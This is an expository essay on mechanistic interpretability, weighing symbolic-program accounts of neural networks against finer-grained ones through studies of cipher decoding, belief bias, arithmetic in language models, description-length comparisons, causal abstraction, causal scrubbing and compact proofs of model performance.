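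The trained network still often used the early shortcut when the answer was on the first line, copying it straight to the end of the program in the earliest layers. The chain-following mechanism took over only where the shortcut would have failed. This didn't affect accuracy on programs of the usual length. In programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy fell sharply if the answer was on the first line and stayed high otherwise.

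Nothing in a program that follows chains would make it fail on the first line in particular, so it does not predict these errors. But a second symbolic rule, "give the number on the first line", largely explains them. This leftover rule is as discrete as the one it supplements, unlike the continuous distance that causes the pizza algorithm's errors. Explaining how the network determines which rule prevails still seems to require the activations.

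### From small networks to large ones

Huang and colleagues recovered short programs that nobody had built into the networks, which counts against the eliminativist view that symbolic descriptions of networks are generally misleading. Modular addition is a problem for implementationalists, because the networks follow the rule on pairs they have never seen without going through its steps. An implementationalist could still reply that the networks implement a different program, one that uses rotations.

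None of this shows what is typical of large models. Researchers chose these tasks because a short solution exists, and they trained each network on only one task. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work for a single layer, and they could test all 12,769 inputs, which is impossible for a model that accepts any text. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, given how varied its training data is, but think the model might contain small programs for particular tasks. They point to induction heads in language models, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The program recovered from a network trained to copy strings works the same way.

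Nanda and colleagues described their modular addition network as fully reverse-engineered, but researchers have since disagreed about how such networks combine the two numbers. They agree about the final scores, so a good fit to the output could not have settled the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR alone, and a large model presumably allows many more candidates.

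*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. It instead uses new transformers trained to preserve the computation of a compiled RASP program while their weights come to resemble those of an ordinary network. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable on language models, but a method that succeeds may still be unreliable there.

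The mechanisms researchers have found in language models look messier than the one in Wu and colleagues' network. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that language models answer questions such as which box contains the medicine by combining several ways of retrieving the answer, including one that relies on position and one that relies on the words themselves. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined how language models handle text that says someone removes an object from a box. The models seem to attach a tag that makes the object's name a less likely answer everywhere, whereas a symbolic program would delete the object from that box's list. The tag should cause errors if another box contains the same kind of object.

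## Errors that the symbolic program does not predict

Researchers can distinguish two mechanisms by their mistakes even when both usually give the same correct answers. Tagging an object's name and deleting it from a box's list are two such mechanisms.

The same reasoning applies to any task with a rule. To decode a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places, a program shifts the letters back in the same way whether they spell "own" or "owl". If a network decodes likely words better than unlikely ones, or is more likely to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, its answers are affected by something the program has no variable for.

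### Ciphers and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted such errors in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a model trained mainly to predict the next word should favour likely text even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are dated.

Their main example was rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, so "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". To vary how likely the decoded text was, they began with 100 sentences from online news, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by using a smaller language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, producing sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They made a third by shuffling the words in each sentence of the second set, except the first and last. GPT-4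 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

The same effect appeared when GPT-4 reversed lists of words. The rule for reversal depends only on the words' positions, yet GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one.

The wrong answers also tended toward likelier words. The researchers changed single words in likely sentences. One altered sentence ended "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own". Across all the altered sentences, both models produced the likelier word more often than the correct one.

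Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The probability of a decoded text, given the cipher text, is proportional to

P(cipher text, given the decoded text) × P(decoded text).

In rot-13 the first factor is 1 for the correct decoding and 0 for every other, so the second factor is irrelevant. But a network that has learnt the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to other decodings. Suppose the cipher text favours "owl" over "own" by 50 to 1, while ordinary English favours "own" in that place by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that GPT-4's behaviour should look as if it performed this calculation.

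How often a task appears on the web mattered as well. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on pairs of tasks that are about equally complex:

| More common task | Accuracy | Less common task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 letters | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 letters | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters of words | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
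| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |

A shift of 3 is common because Julius Caesar used it, and the formula with 9/5 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often on web pages. GPT-4 scored 82% at sorting numbers in one order and 80% in the other, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI trained its o1 model to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the earlier study with a preview version of o1 from September 2024.

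The influence of task frequency had mostly disappeared in o1, which scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, compared with GPT-4's 3%. But task frequency still affected accuracy on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On the less likely sentences, it decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 used far more hidden text on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones.

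The likelihood of the answer still affected o1's accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap was about as wide. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter while o1 writes its chain of thought, or when it selects one line of reasoning because the resulting answer looks plausible.

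Reasoning models much stronger than o1 have appeared since, and o1's scores are a poor guide to how often they fail. Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show that the bias had gone, because an easy test can hide it, as the i-word lists show.

### Believable conclusions

A judgement of logical validity should depend only on an argument's form. The argument "all students read, some people who read write essays, so some students write essays" has the same form as "all students read, some people who read are professors, so some students are professors". That form, "all A are B, some B are C, so some A are C", is invalid because the Bs that are C need not include any As. A program that checks the form rejects both arguments, but people are much more likely to accept the one about essays.

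Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written problems of this kind to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5. The people and all the models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. Their main bias was to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. The problems that people found difficult also tended to be difficult for the models.

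The effect depended on the task. People and models were usually right about questions such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles?", and the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy.

A harder test, the Wason selection task, uses four cards, such as D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule, such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Checking this rule requires turning over D and 7, but many people choose 3 instead of 7. People find the same problem easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and three of the five models did clearly better with realistic rules, while the other two models showed a weaker advantage.

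More recent work suggests that better models still show the effect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found belief bias in most of them. Yet the models were much better at judging logical form than at judging whether a conclusion was plausible, which is the reverse of the usual human pattern. So plausibility can interfere with a model's formal reasoning even when the model is good at formal logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites a study that found content effects in other rules of propositional logic too.

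If the question is whether networks reason as well as people, a defender of symbolic programs can fairly reply that people make these errors too, and that nobody should hold networks to a higher standard. The reply helps less in deciding whether networks run a symbolic program, because whether people run one is equally in dispute.

The reply is incomplete without an explanation of how a sound program produces the bias. Perhaps people check the form of an argument when they make the effort and otherwise judge it by whether they believe the conclusion. If so, people who take longer should show less bias. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing response times and error patterns as well as accuracy, and response times in the Wason task are some evidence against the reply. The slowest participants did better than the rest, but mainly on the realistic rules, so they still showed a large gap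 between realistic and arbitrary rules. However, participants chose their own pace, and slow ones may differ from fast ones in other ways.

These studies provide little evidence about how plausibility affects the computation. Researchers have examined the internals of models doing arithmetic and can better explain where those errors come from.

### Adding 36 and 59

The school method for 36 + 59 adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, uses a different method. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how internal features contribute to one another and to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe these graphs in a companion paper.

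Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path combines approximate sizes, such as "about 40 plus about 60", and gets roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is 95. Haiku doesn't carry a 1, because the approximate sum already includes it.

This account predicts errors of exactly ten. The estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer. But if the estimate is 89, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, and the model's answer is ten too small. The school method can also produce 85 if someone forgets to carry the 1. Adding 32 and 57 involves no carry, so that mistake can't happen there, but a bad estimate could still produce 79 or 99.

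### Answers that are wrong by ten

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, collected data that could distinguish these explanations, though for an older model, GPT-J. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, that number was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%.

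Forgotten carries, which the researchers first suspected, don't explain why some of GPT-J's answers were too small by ten. If they did, the last digits in all of those sums would add up to ten or more, as 45 of the 100 possible pairs do. But such pairs were not significantly more common in those sums than in the rest. GPT-J therefore can't be using the school method and merely forgetting to carry now and then.

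Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the way the models represent numbers. The vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so 6, 16 and 26 share a position on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix because numbers move along a line as they go round the circles. They think the models add by combining angles, as small networks do in modular addition.

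On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°. The number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95.

If a candidate answer scores on each circle the cosine of its angular distance from the right answer, and all four circles count equally, the scores for 36 + 59 are:

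| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The answer that is off by ten has the second-highest score, far above the one that is off by one, because it falls at the same point as the right answer on three of the four circles. The real scores are messier than in this simplified version, but they also rise and fall with a period of ten. They tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why GPT-J is more often ten too low than ten too high.

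GPT-J seems to use the helix. The researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number, then inserted the formula's vector for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

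Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model would use circles. A straight line fitted GPT-J's number vectors very well, with an R² of 0.997, yet adding along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, because small errors in position led to the wrong number. Ordinary decimal digits solve the same problem, and they point out that digits are a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. A symbolic description in terms of digits is therefore partly right about GPT-J, since the circle with period 10 works much like a last digit, but there is no exact symbol for the tens.

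Llama 3.1 8B also seems to use this machinery for dates. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, when asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. If so, its mistakes with months should resemble its mistakes with sums. If the sum came out ten too small, the model would get 4 instead of 14 and answer April instead of February. A program that counts forward through the months would have no particular reason to make that mistake.

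### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, the parts of the model identified as important for arithmetic accounted for 96% of its performance, by the paper's measure, when everything else was fixed at its average value. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic.

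Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the inputs, such as being even. The right answer, 158, gets the highest score because many neurons each raise its score a little. The researchers automatically classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of partial rules without any overall procedure.

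To test this, they switched off all the neurons of one type and measured accuracy on problems to which the corresponding rule applied. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on problems to which the rule did not apply. The model still solved most of the problems where the rule applied, because other rules still supported the right answer.

A programmer could write each of these heuristics as an if-then rule. Nikankin and colleagues roughly tested whether the rules that apply to a problem predict the model's errors, by comparing 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. If the errors came from missing heuristics, the failed problems should have had fewer applicable neurons, but on average they had more. They had slightly less total support for the right answer, measured by how strongly each neuron fired and how much it raised that answer's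 score. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the strengths of the heuristics predict the errors to some extent, while a list of the rules does not.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

The three accounts have much the same ingredients, though they seem to disagree because one describes two paths, another a single trigonometric algorithm, and the third no algorithm at all. A neuron that responds to even numbers uses the circle with period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 estimates size, as Haiku's approximate path does. Haiku's last-digit path serves the same function as the circle with period 10.

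How these ingredients fit together remains in dispute. Kantamneni and Tegmark hold that GPT-J first constructs a vector for a + b, mostly in layers 14 to 18, and that later layers convert this vector into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues hold that many neurons independently push the output towards the answer. Both teams studied GPT-J, so their claims compete, and the evidence somewhat favours the first. Inserting a nine-number helix for a + b at the end of the prompt did much to restore the right answer, which is hard to explain if the model never represents the sum as a single quantity. Some of the heuristic neurons may be the ones that read this vector. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines a and b, which a collection of heuristics might carry out.

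The balance may differ in other models. The helix for a + b fitted Llama3.1-8B less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that model probably uses additional methods. For integer division and multiplying by 1.5 in GPT-J, the helix also did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same vectors, so a trigonometric account of addition needn't extend to all of arithmetic. Both studies used models that treat a number such as 59 as one token. The school method would be more useful in a model that reads 5 and 9 separately.

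### Limited memory and noisy data

Someone who thinks the network implements a symbolic program can blame all the errors above on limited memory or misread data, but has to say which errors each cause should produce.

A program with limited memory should make more errors on longer inputs and on problems with more steps, and fewer when it has room to write down intermediate results. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 fits this, although the two models also differ in their training. But limited memory would not make a shift of 2 harder than a shift of 3, which takes more counting. We could explain GPT-4's scores by supposing that it has stored tables for a few familiar shifts and no general rule. This would still be a symbolic program, but not the program "shift back by n", and we could not have guessed which tables it contains without knowing which shifts are common on the web.

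If the program misreads letters at random, we should expect mistakes throughout the sentence, many of them non-words such as "owk", but we should not expect unlikely words to turn into likely ones. Adding a spelling corrector that favors likely text would account for such changes. The enlarged program also makes the new prediction that the output should depend less on the cipher text as the decoding gets worse. GPT-4's errors support this prediction. Its answers were on average 3.4 single-letter changes away from the correct text with a shift of 13, and 68.4 away with a shift of 10. Some of the answers for the shift of 10 were famous quotations, including the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

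So the corrector is more than an excuse. But it needs a probability for any sentence, and no short list of rules provides that. The defender would have to take these probabilities from the network itself.

Noise could also explain why GPT-J's answers are sometimes off by ten, if the program stores each digit separately and sometimes misreads the tens. But this explanation must also assume that tens are harder to read than units and that a misread digit usually becomes one of its neighbours. Both patterns follow from the circles. In the simplified scores for 36 + 59, 94 gets 1.12, 85 gets 3.81 and 75 gets 3.31, so the model should rarely miss by one, and should miss by ten more often than by twenty.

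## Comparing a coarse explanation with a fine one

Someone who thinks GPT-J stores digits can add both assumptions to the program, which then also predicts that GPT-J will often be off by ten. The errors alone no longer favour the fine-grained explanation, which uses the network's activations, over the coarse-grained one, which uses a few symbols and rules. A fair comparison also has to count how much each explanation assumes.

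### Where a residual comes from

The residual is the part of a network's behaviour that a given program fails to predict, so it depends on the program. If a network answers 85 to 36 + 59, that answer is in the residual of ordinary addition, but a program with a rule for misreading tens might predict it. The residual also differs from the network's mistakes, because a good program would predict those too.

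Some of the coarse explanation's misses may be noise. A trained network normally follows a fixed procedure, so "noise" here means misses with no pattern that would help predict the next one.

Another possible source is the analyst, who may have tested the wrong program or looked for its variables in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypothesis can miss causal structure. McCoy and colleagues found an example in GPT-OSS. Edits that moved words according to sentence structure usually worked, while edits based only on word order mostly failed. Someone who tried only the word-order edits would have found a large residual and might have concluded that the model had no symbols for sentence structure.

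The remaining source of misses is lawful lower-level structure, meaning that the misses depend in a regular way on activations or weights that have no counterpart in the program. For example, the pizza network's errors depend on the distance between two numbers on a circle. Only this source supports the claim that the network is more than an implementation. A single residual can come from all three sources at once.

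### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher makes 1,000 interventions on a network, and her program predicts the result of 900 of them. In 200 of the 1,000 cases, the right answer is a rare word.

If the 100 misses were unrelated to rarity, about 20 of them would fall among the rare answers, which make up a fifth of the cases. Chance would seldom produce fewer than 12 or more than 28. Suppose she finds 90 misses among the rare answers. The miss rate is then 90/200 = 45% for rare answers and 10/800 = 1.25% for the rest. The program is missing something systematic, and she can predict that it is likely to fail again on rare answers. GPT-4's trouble with unlikely sentences was a real example of this pattern.

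She has to be careful about how she found the pattern. If she had sorted the misses by a hundred different properties, such as word length or first letter, the counts for a few properties would probably have fallen outside the range of 12 to 28 by luck. Repeating the count on 1,000 new interventions guards against this.

The pattern rules out pure noise, but it doesn't show whether just the program is wrong or the whole symbolic approach is. She might notice that most of the rare answers are plurals, for which her program has no rule. If adding a rule for plurals removes the misses, on new inputs as well as old ones, she had the wrong program, and the network's symbols were richer than she thought.

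If no rule of that sort works, she can look at the activations. Perhaps the network scores every candidate word and boosts the scores of common words. It would then miss a rare answer whenever that answer's original score is higher than a common word's by less than the boost. The size of this difference would explain why the network got 110 of the 200 rare answers right. The program can't be used to explain this because it treats all 200 alike.

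### A clause for every exception

A symbolic theorist can answer any miss by patching the program. The obvious patch here is "if the right answer is rare, give the nearest common word", but it makes the fit worse. Even if it predicts all 90 misses among the rare answers, it mispredicts the 110 that the program already had right, so the matches fall from 900 to 880. The theorist could instead list all 100 misses as exceptions and reach a perfect score, but that score would be no evidence for the program, because anyone can do the same for any behaviour.

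The usual remedy is to penalize length. Under the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best explanation is the one that minimizes the number of bits needed to write it down plus the number needed to record whatever it leaves undetermined. Recording an event to which the explanation gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so less probable events take more bits.

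If all the researcher knows is that 10% of the cases are misses, each match costs 0.15 bits and each miss costs 3.32. Recording which of the 1,000 cases are misses then takes about 469 bits. The table compares this with other accounts (the bits that record the wrong answers themselves are left out):

| Account of the misses | Bits to record which cases are misses |
|---|---|
| 10% of all cases miss | 469 |
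| 45% of rare answers miss, 1.25% of others | 276 |
| 95 of the 100 cases with a small lead miss, 5 of the other 900 | 73 |
| A list of all 100 misses | 0, but the list itself takes about 464 |

The clause about rarity saves 193 bits, so it is worth adding if the theorist can state it in fewer than 193 bits, or about 24 typed characters. The list saves almost nothing, because picking 100 cases out of 1,000 takes almost as many bits as the list replaces. This answers the patching objection. A theorist can add any clause, but only clauses that cover many cases save more bits than they take to state.

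The account based on the network's lead needs more than the 73 bits that make it seem the clear winner, because that total doesn't include a way to calculate the lead. The lead is an internal quantity, and anyone who wants to use it to predict a new case has to calculate it. If that requires running the whole network, the explanation has to include the weights. For a model with 410 million weights of 16 bits each, that adds 6.56 billion bits, far more than the account could save on 1,000 cases. A short formula for the lead could add fewer bits than it saves.

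The savings grow with the number of cases, while the length of the explanation stays the same. At the same rates, the clause about rarity would save 193,000 bits on a million cases. A fine-grained explanation can therefore be too long to justify for a small set of tests but worth its length for everything a language model does in a day. The result also depends on the language of the explanation, since a built-in word for "cosine" makes the clock shorter to describe and a word for "digit" does the same for the school method. A translation between two general-purpose languages has a fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as the data grow, but it can easily determine the result of a close comparison over 1,000 cases.

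Even an exact program can fail by this standard. The 16-million-line program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a small transformer did not compress anything, but the three-line version did.

### Real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used compression to determine when a coarse description picks out something real. He proposed that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data takes fewer bits than listing every detail. He illustrated this with pictures of alternating black and white blocks, with different amounts of noise added.

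Listing every dot in a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, one can describe the pattern of blocks in a few words and record the exceptions in about 73 bits. With 10% wrong, the exceptions take about 422 bits, still a large saving. With 50% wrong, the pattern is gone and the exceptions take the full 900 bits.

By this standard, a program that fails on 10% of interventions can still describe a real pattern in the network, even if an eliminativist might call the program a fiction because of those failures. That pattern need not be the only real one. Dennett allowed that two observers may describe the same data with different patterns, one simpler and one more accurate, and that both may do well.

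He also discussed the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Five "on" cells in a certain shape form a "glider", which moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rule, but someone who follows them can predict the grid far ahead without calculating each cell. The prediction fails when a glider hits debris that the observer has ignored. Like the cells, a network's activations follow exact rules that don't include the larger pattern. How reliable predictions from the larger pattern are depends on how often ignored debris disrupts it.

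A rule can compress a network's answers even if the network doesn't implement it. A complete table of addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits. The textbook rule replaces it with one line, but the networks trained on this task don't follow the steps of that rule. A rule captures a pattern in the mechanism only if it compresses the results of interventions on the network as well as its ordinary answers.

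### How much detail a cause needs

Another reason to prefer a coarse explanation comes from the philosophy of causation. In 1992, Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that has been trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was scarlet" and "because it was red" both seem true, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so "scarlet" includes detail that made no difference. "Because it was coloured" includes too little detail, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle. Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with no more and no less detail than the effect requires.

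James Woodward later stated the idea in terms of interventions. A good causal variable includes only the distinctions that change the effect. An edit that turns "dogs" into "cats" in a network may change thousands of activations. If every vector that encodes "cats" as the subject leads to the same answer, the symbol is the proportional cause, and the exact vector is unnecessary detail, like the shade of red.

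Woodward also discusses conditional irrelevance, a condition that fits networks well. It holds when, once the coarse variable is fixed, further changes in the finer ones make no difference to the effect. A researcher can test this by finding two runs in which the program is in the same state but the activations differ, then swapping the activations. In the invented example, such swaps would hardly ever matter for common answers but often matter for rare ones, because the size of the lead would change.

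Whether a symbolic explanation is enough depends on which effect we want to explain. Softmax gives the higher-scoring of two words the larger probability however small the difference in scores, so the symbol is enough to explain which word is more probable. Explaining how much more probable it is requires the scores. An implementationalist who considers only the network's answers and a limitivist who considers its probabilities may both be right about the effect they have chosen.

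Proportionality is also too easy to achieve if one can define variables freely. A researcher could define a variable as "any activation vector from which the remaining layers produce the answer 'cats'". It would be perfectly proportional but explain nothing, because it only restates the effect, much as an unrestricted alignment map can. Besides being proportional, a variable therefore needs a short description that doesn't mention the answer.

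The coarse explanation is better when its errors on new inputs have no pattern and the finer variables make no difference to the effect being explained. It has a further advantage if one program fits many networks with different weights, because each network may need its own fine-grained explanation.

Even then, McGrath and Russin's point about informative implementations holds. Proportionality may make the coarse concepts indispensable, but a researcher can find out that the activations make no further difference only by examining them.

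### Measuring an approximate match

Geiger and colleagues describe the goal of mechanistic interpretability as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network. Exact causal abstraction requires a program to match the network perfectly, so it can't rank programs that all have some mismatches. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, instead measure how far a program is from a perfect match.

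There are two ways to work out what an intervention does in the program's terms. One can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state into the program's variables. Or one can translate the intervention first and run the program. In an exact abstraction, both routes always lead to the same state. If τ stands for the translation, the distance is

max dist(τ(network's state), program's state),

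where the maximum covers all inputs and all permitted interventions. The program is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if this distance is at most α. A tolerance of zero is exact abstraction.

The worst case is a strict measure. If a match counts as 0 and a miss as 1, a single miss makes the distance 1, so a program that matches 999 times out of 1,000 scores no better than one that never matches. Beckers and colleagues define less strict versions for when some inputs are more likely than others. One averages the distance over inputs for each intervention and keeps the worst average. Another measures how often the distance reaches some threshold, which suits people who worry only about serious errors. If GPT-OSS's 31 kinds of edit each counted as one intervention, the first version would give the failure rate of the kind that failed most often, rather than the average across all kinds.

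One change to a symbol can correspond to many different changes in the activations, some of them bizarre. Beckers and colleagues compare this to setting a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. They suggest weighting each low-level change by how likely it is to be the one that occurs. For a network, this would give more weight to activation vectors from actual runs than to arbitrary ones.

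The researcher chooses how to measure distance, and this choice can reverse the result of the comparison. If the right answer is 95, then 94 is numerically closer than 85, but 85 is closer on most of the circles GPT-J uses to represent numbers.

The account by Beckers and colleagues also bears on limitivism. They explain the ideal gas law in two steps, first assuming that the particles collide without friction, then replacing their energy of motion with temperature. Limitivism similarly suggests that the trained network is close to an idealized network that implements the program exactly. But Beckers and colleagues show that an approximate abstraction can't always be split into an approximation and an exact abstraction, so a 90% match isn't enough to show that such an idealized network exists nearby.

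### Scrambling what should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis about a network by making many replacements that should not hurt the network's performance if the hypothesis is correct. The hypothesis pairs parts of the network with steps of a program and treats everything else as unimportant.

In one of its examples, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D determines whether either check succeeded, and part C is irrelevant. Under this hypothesis, a researcher running the network on (5, 6, 7) can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. She can replace C's activation with one from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis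 allows, choosing the inputs at random.

Redwood Research takes the replacements from real inputs because setting C to zero could give later layers values they never normally receive. The network might then fail even if the hypothesis was correct, since the hypothesis is only that C's activation carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without C.

An accurate hypothesis should leave the network's average error, or loss, about the same. The method's appendix, also called *Causal scrubbing*, measures success by the percentage of loss recovered:

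(loss with shuffled answers − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled answers − original loss).

This percentage can make a poor hypothesis look good. Suppose a network distinguishes two equally common cases almost perfectly, with a loss near 0. Shuffling the right answers makes it confidently wrong half the time, which might raise the loss to 4. If scrubbing raises the loss to 1, the hypothesis recovers 75%. But a predictor that always gave both cases even odds would do better, with a loss of 0.69.

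*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small made-up computations whose workings were fully known. One added four digits in a fixed order, and each of 24 hypotheses gave a different order. The correct hypothesis had an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and the error rose with the number of wrong steps in a hypothesis. So the method can grade hypotheses sensibly.

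Scrubbing can also give a perfect score to a false hypothesis. Another computation added up a list of numbers, but its answer was always 2 too high. The last number was always 1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis this number didn't matter, so scrubbing replaced it at random. This removed the error in a quarter of cases, doubled it to 4 in another quarter, and changed nothing in the other half. The average error stayed at 2, so the hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss. Checking individual cases would have shown that the hypothesis was false, because the error changed in half of them.

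Such cancellation is more likely when a network performs badly. This is a serious drawback for studying residuals, because many of the interesting cases are mistakes. One remedy is to compare the scrubbed output with the network's original output instead of the right answer. In the example, the two outputs differ by 2 half the time, so the average difference is 1, and the false hypothesis no longer gets a perfect score.

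Scrubbing also doesn't test how the parts named in a hypothesis work internally. A hypothesis that specifies only that a certain part sorts a list will pass whichever sorting method the part uses. The appendix states that more specific hypotheses are preferable, other things being equal, but doesn't define "specific". *Practical Pitfalls* suggests making more precise claims about more of the activations, which raises the question of length again.

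*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. It applied these tests to six circuits from earlier research.

### Guarantees from short proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test an explanation's fit and length together. They reason that a good explanation of a network should make it possible to prove with little computation that the network is accurate. The proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, so good cases can't offset bad ones.

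Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. Between 40 and 35, 40 gets 99.8% of the weight. Between 40 and 39, it gets 77%, and against three 39s it gets only 53%. "Copy the largest number" is therefore a good summary, although the head spreads its weight across the numbers, and the network usually gives the right answer even when the weights are close.

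A proof by brute force runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. It takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and establishes the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the network to shorten the proof. The network's structure allowed them to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and because the order of the numbers hardly matters, they could assume the worst order each time. This took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.31%.

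Shorter proofs guaranteed less. With about 2²¹ operations, the guarantee fell to 70.2%, and to 34.9% without a step based on the discovery that some quantities in the network barely vary. Several of the crudest approximations guaranteed practically nothing. Across the 102 strategies tried, shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the mechanism.

They also compared proofs of the same type on different networks. Some short proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. The guarantee was better for networks where this approximation was closer to the truth. In the clearest case, closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks. A shorter explanation thus loses less accuracy when it describes what the network does.

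The short proofs' losses came largely from small leftover effects with no known structure. In the trained networks these effects are nearly harmless. Removing the part of the attention scores that depends on position changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. But without an account of how such effects combine, a short proof has to assume that they add up in the worst way, and the assumed error can be orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

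A symbolic summary can therefore describe a network's behaviour well and still support only a weak guarantee. A weak guarantee doesn't show that the effects the summary leaves out are useful, so it is poor evidence that the network is more than an implementation of a symbolic program.

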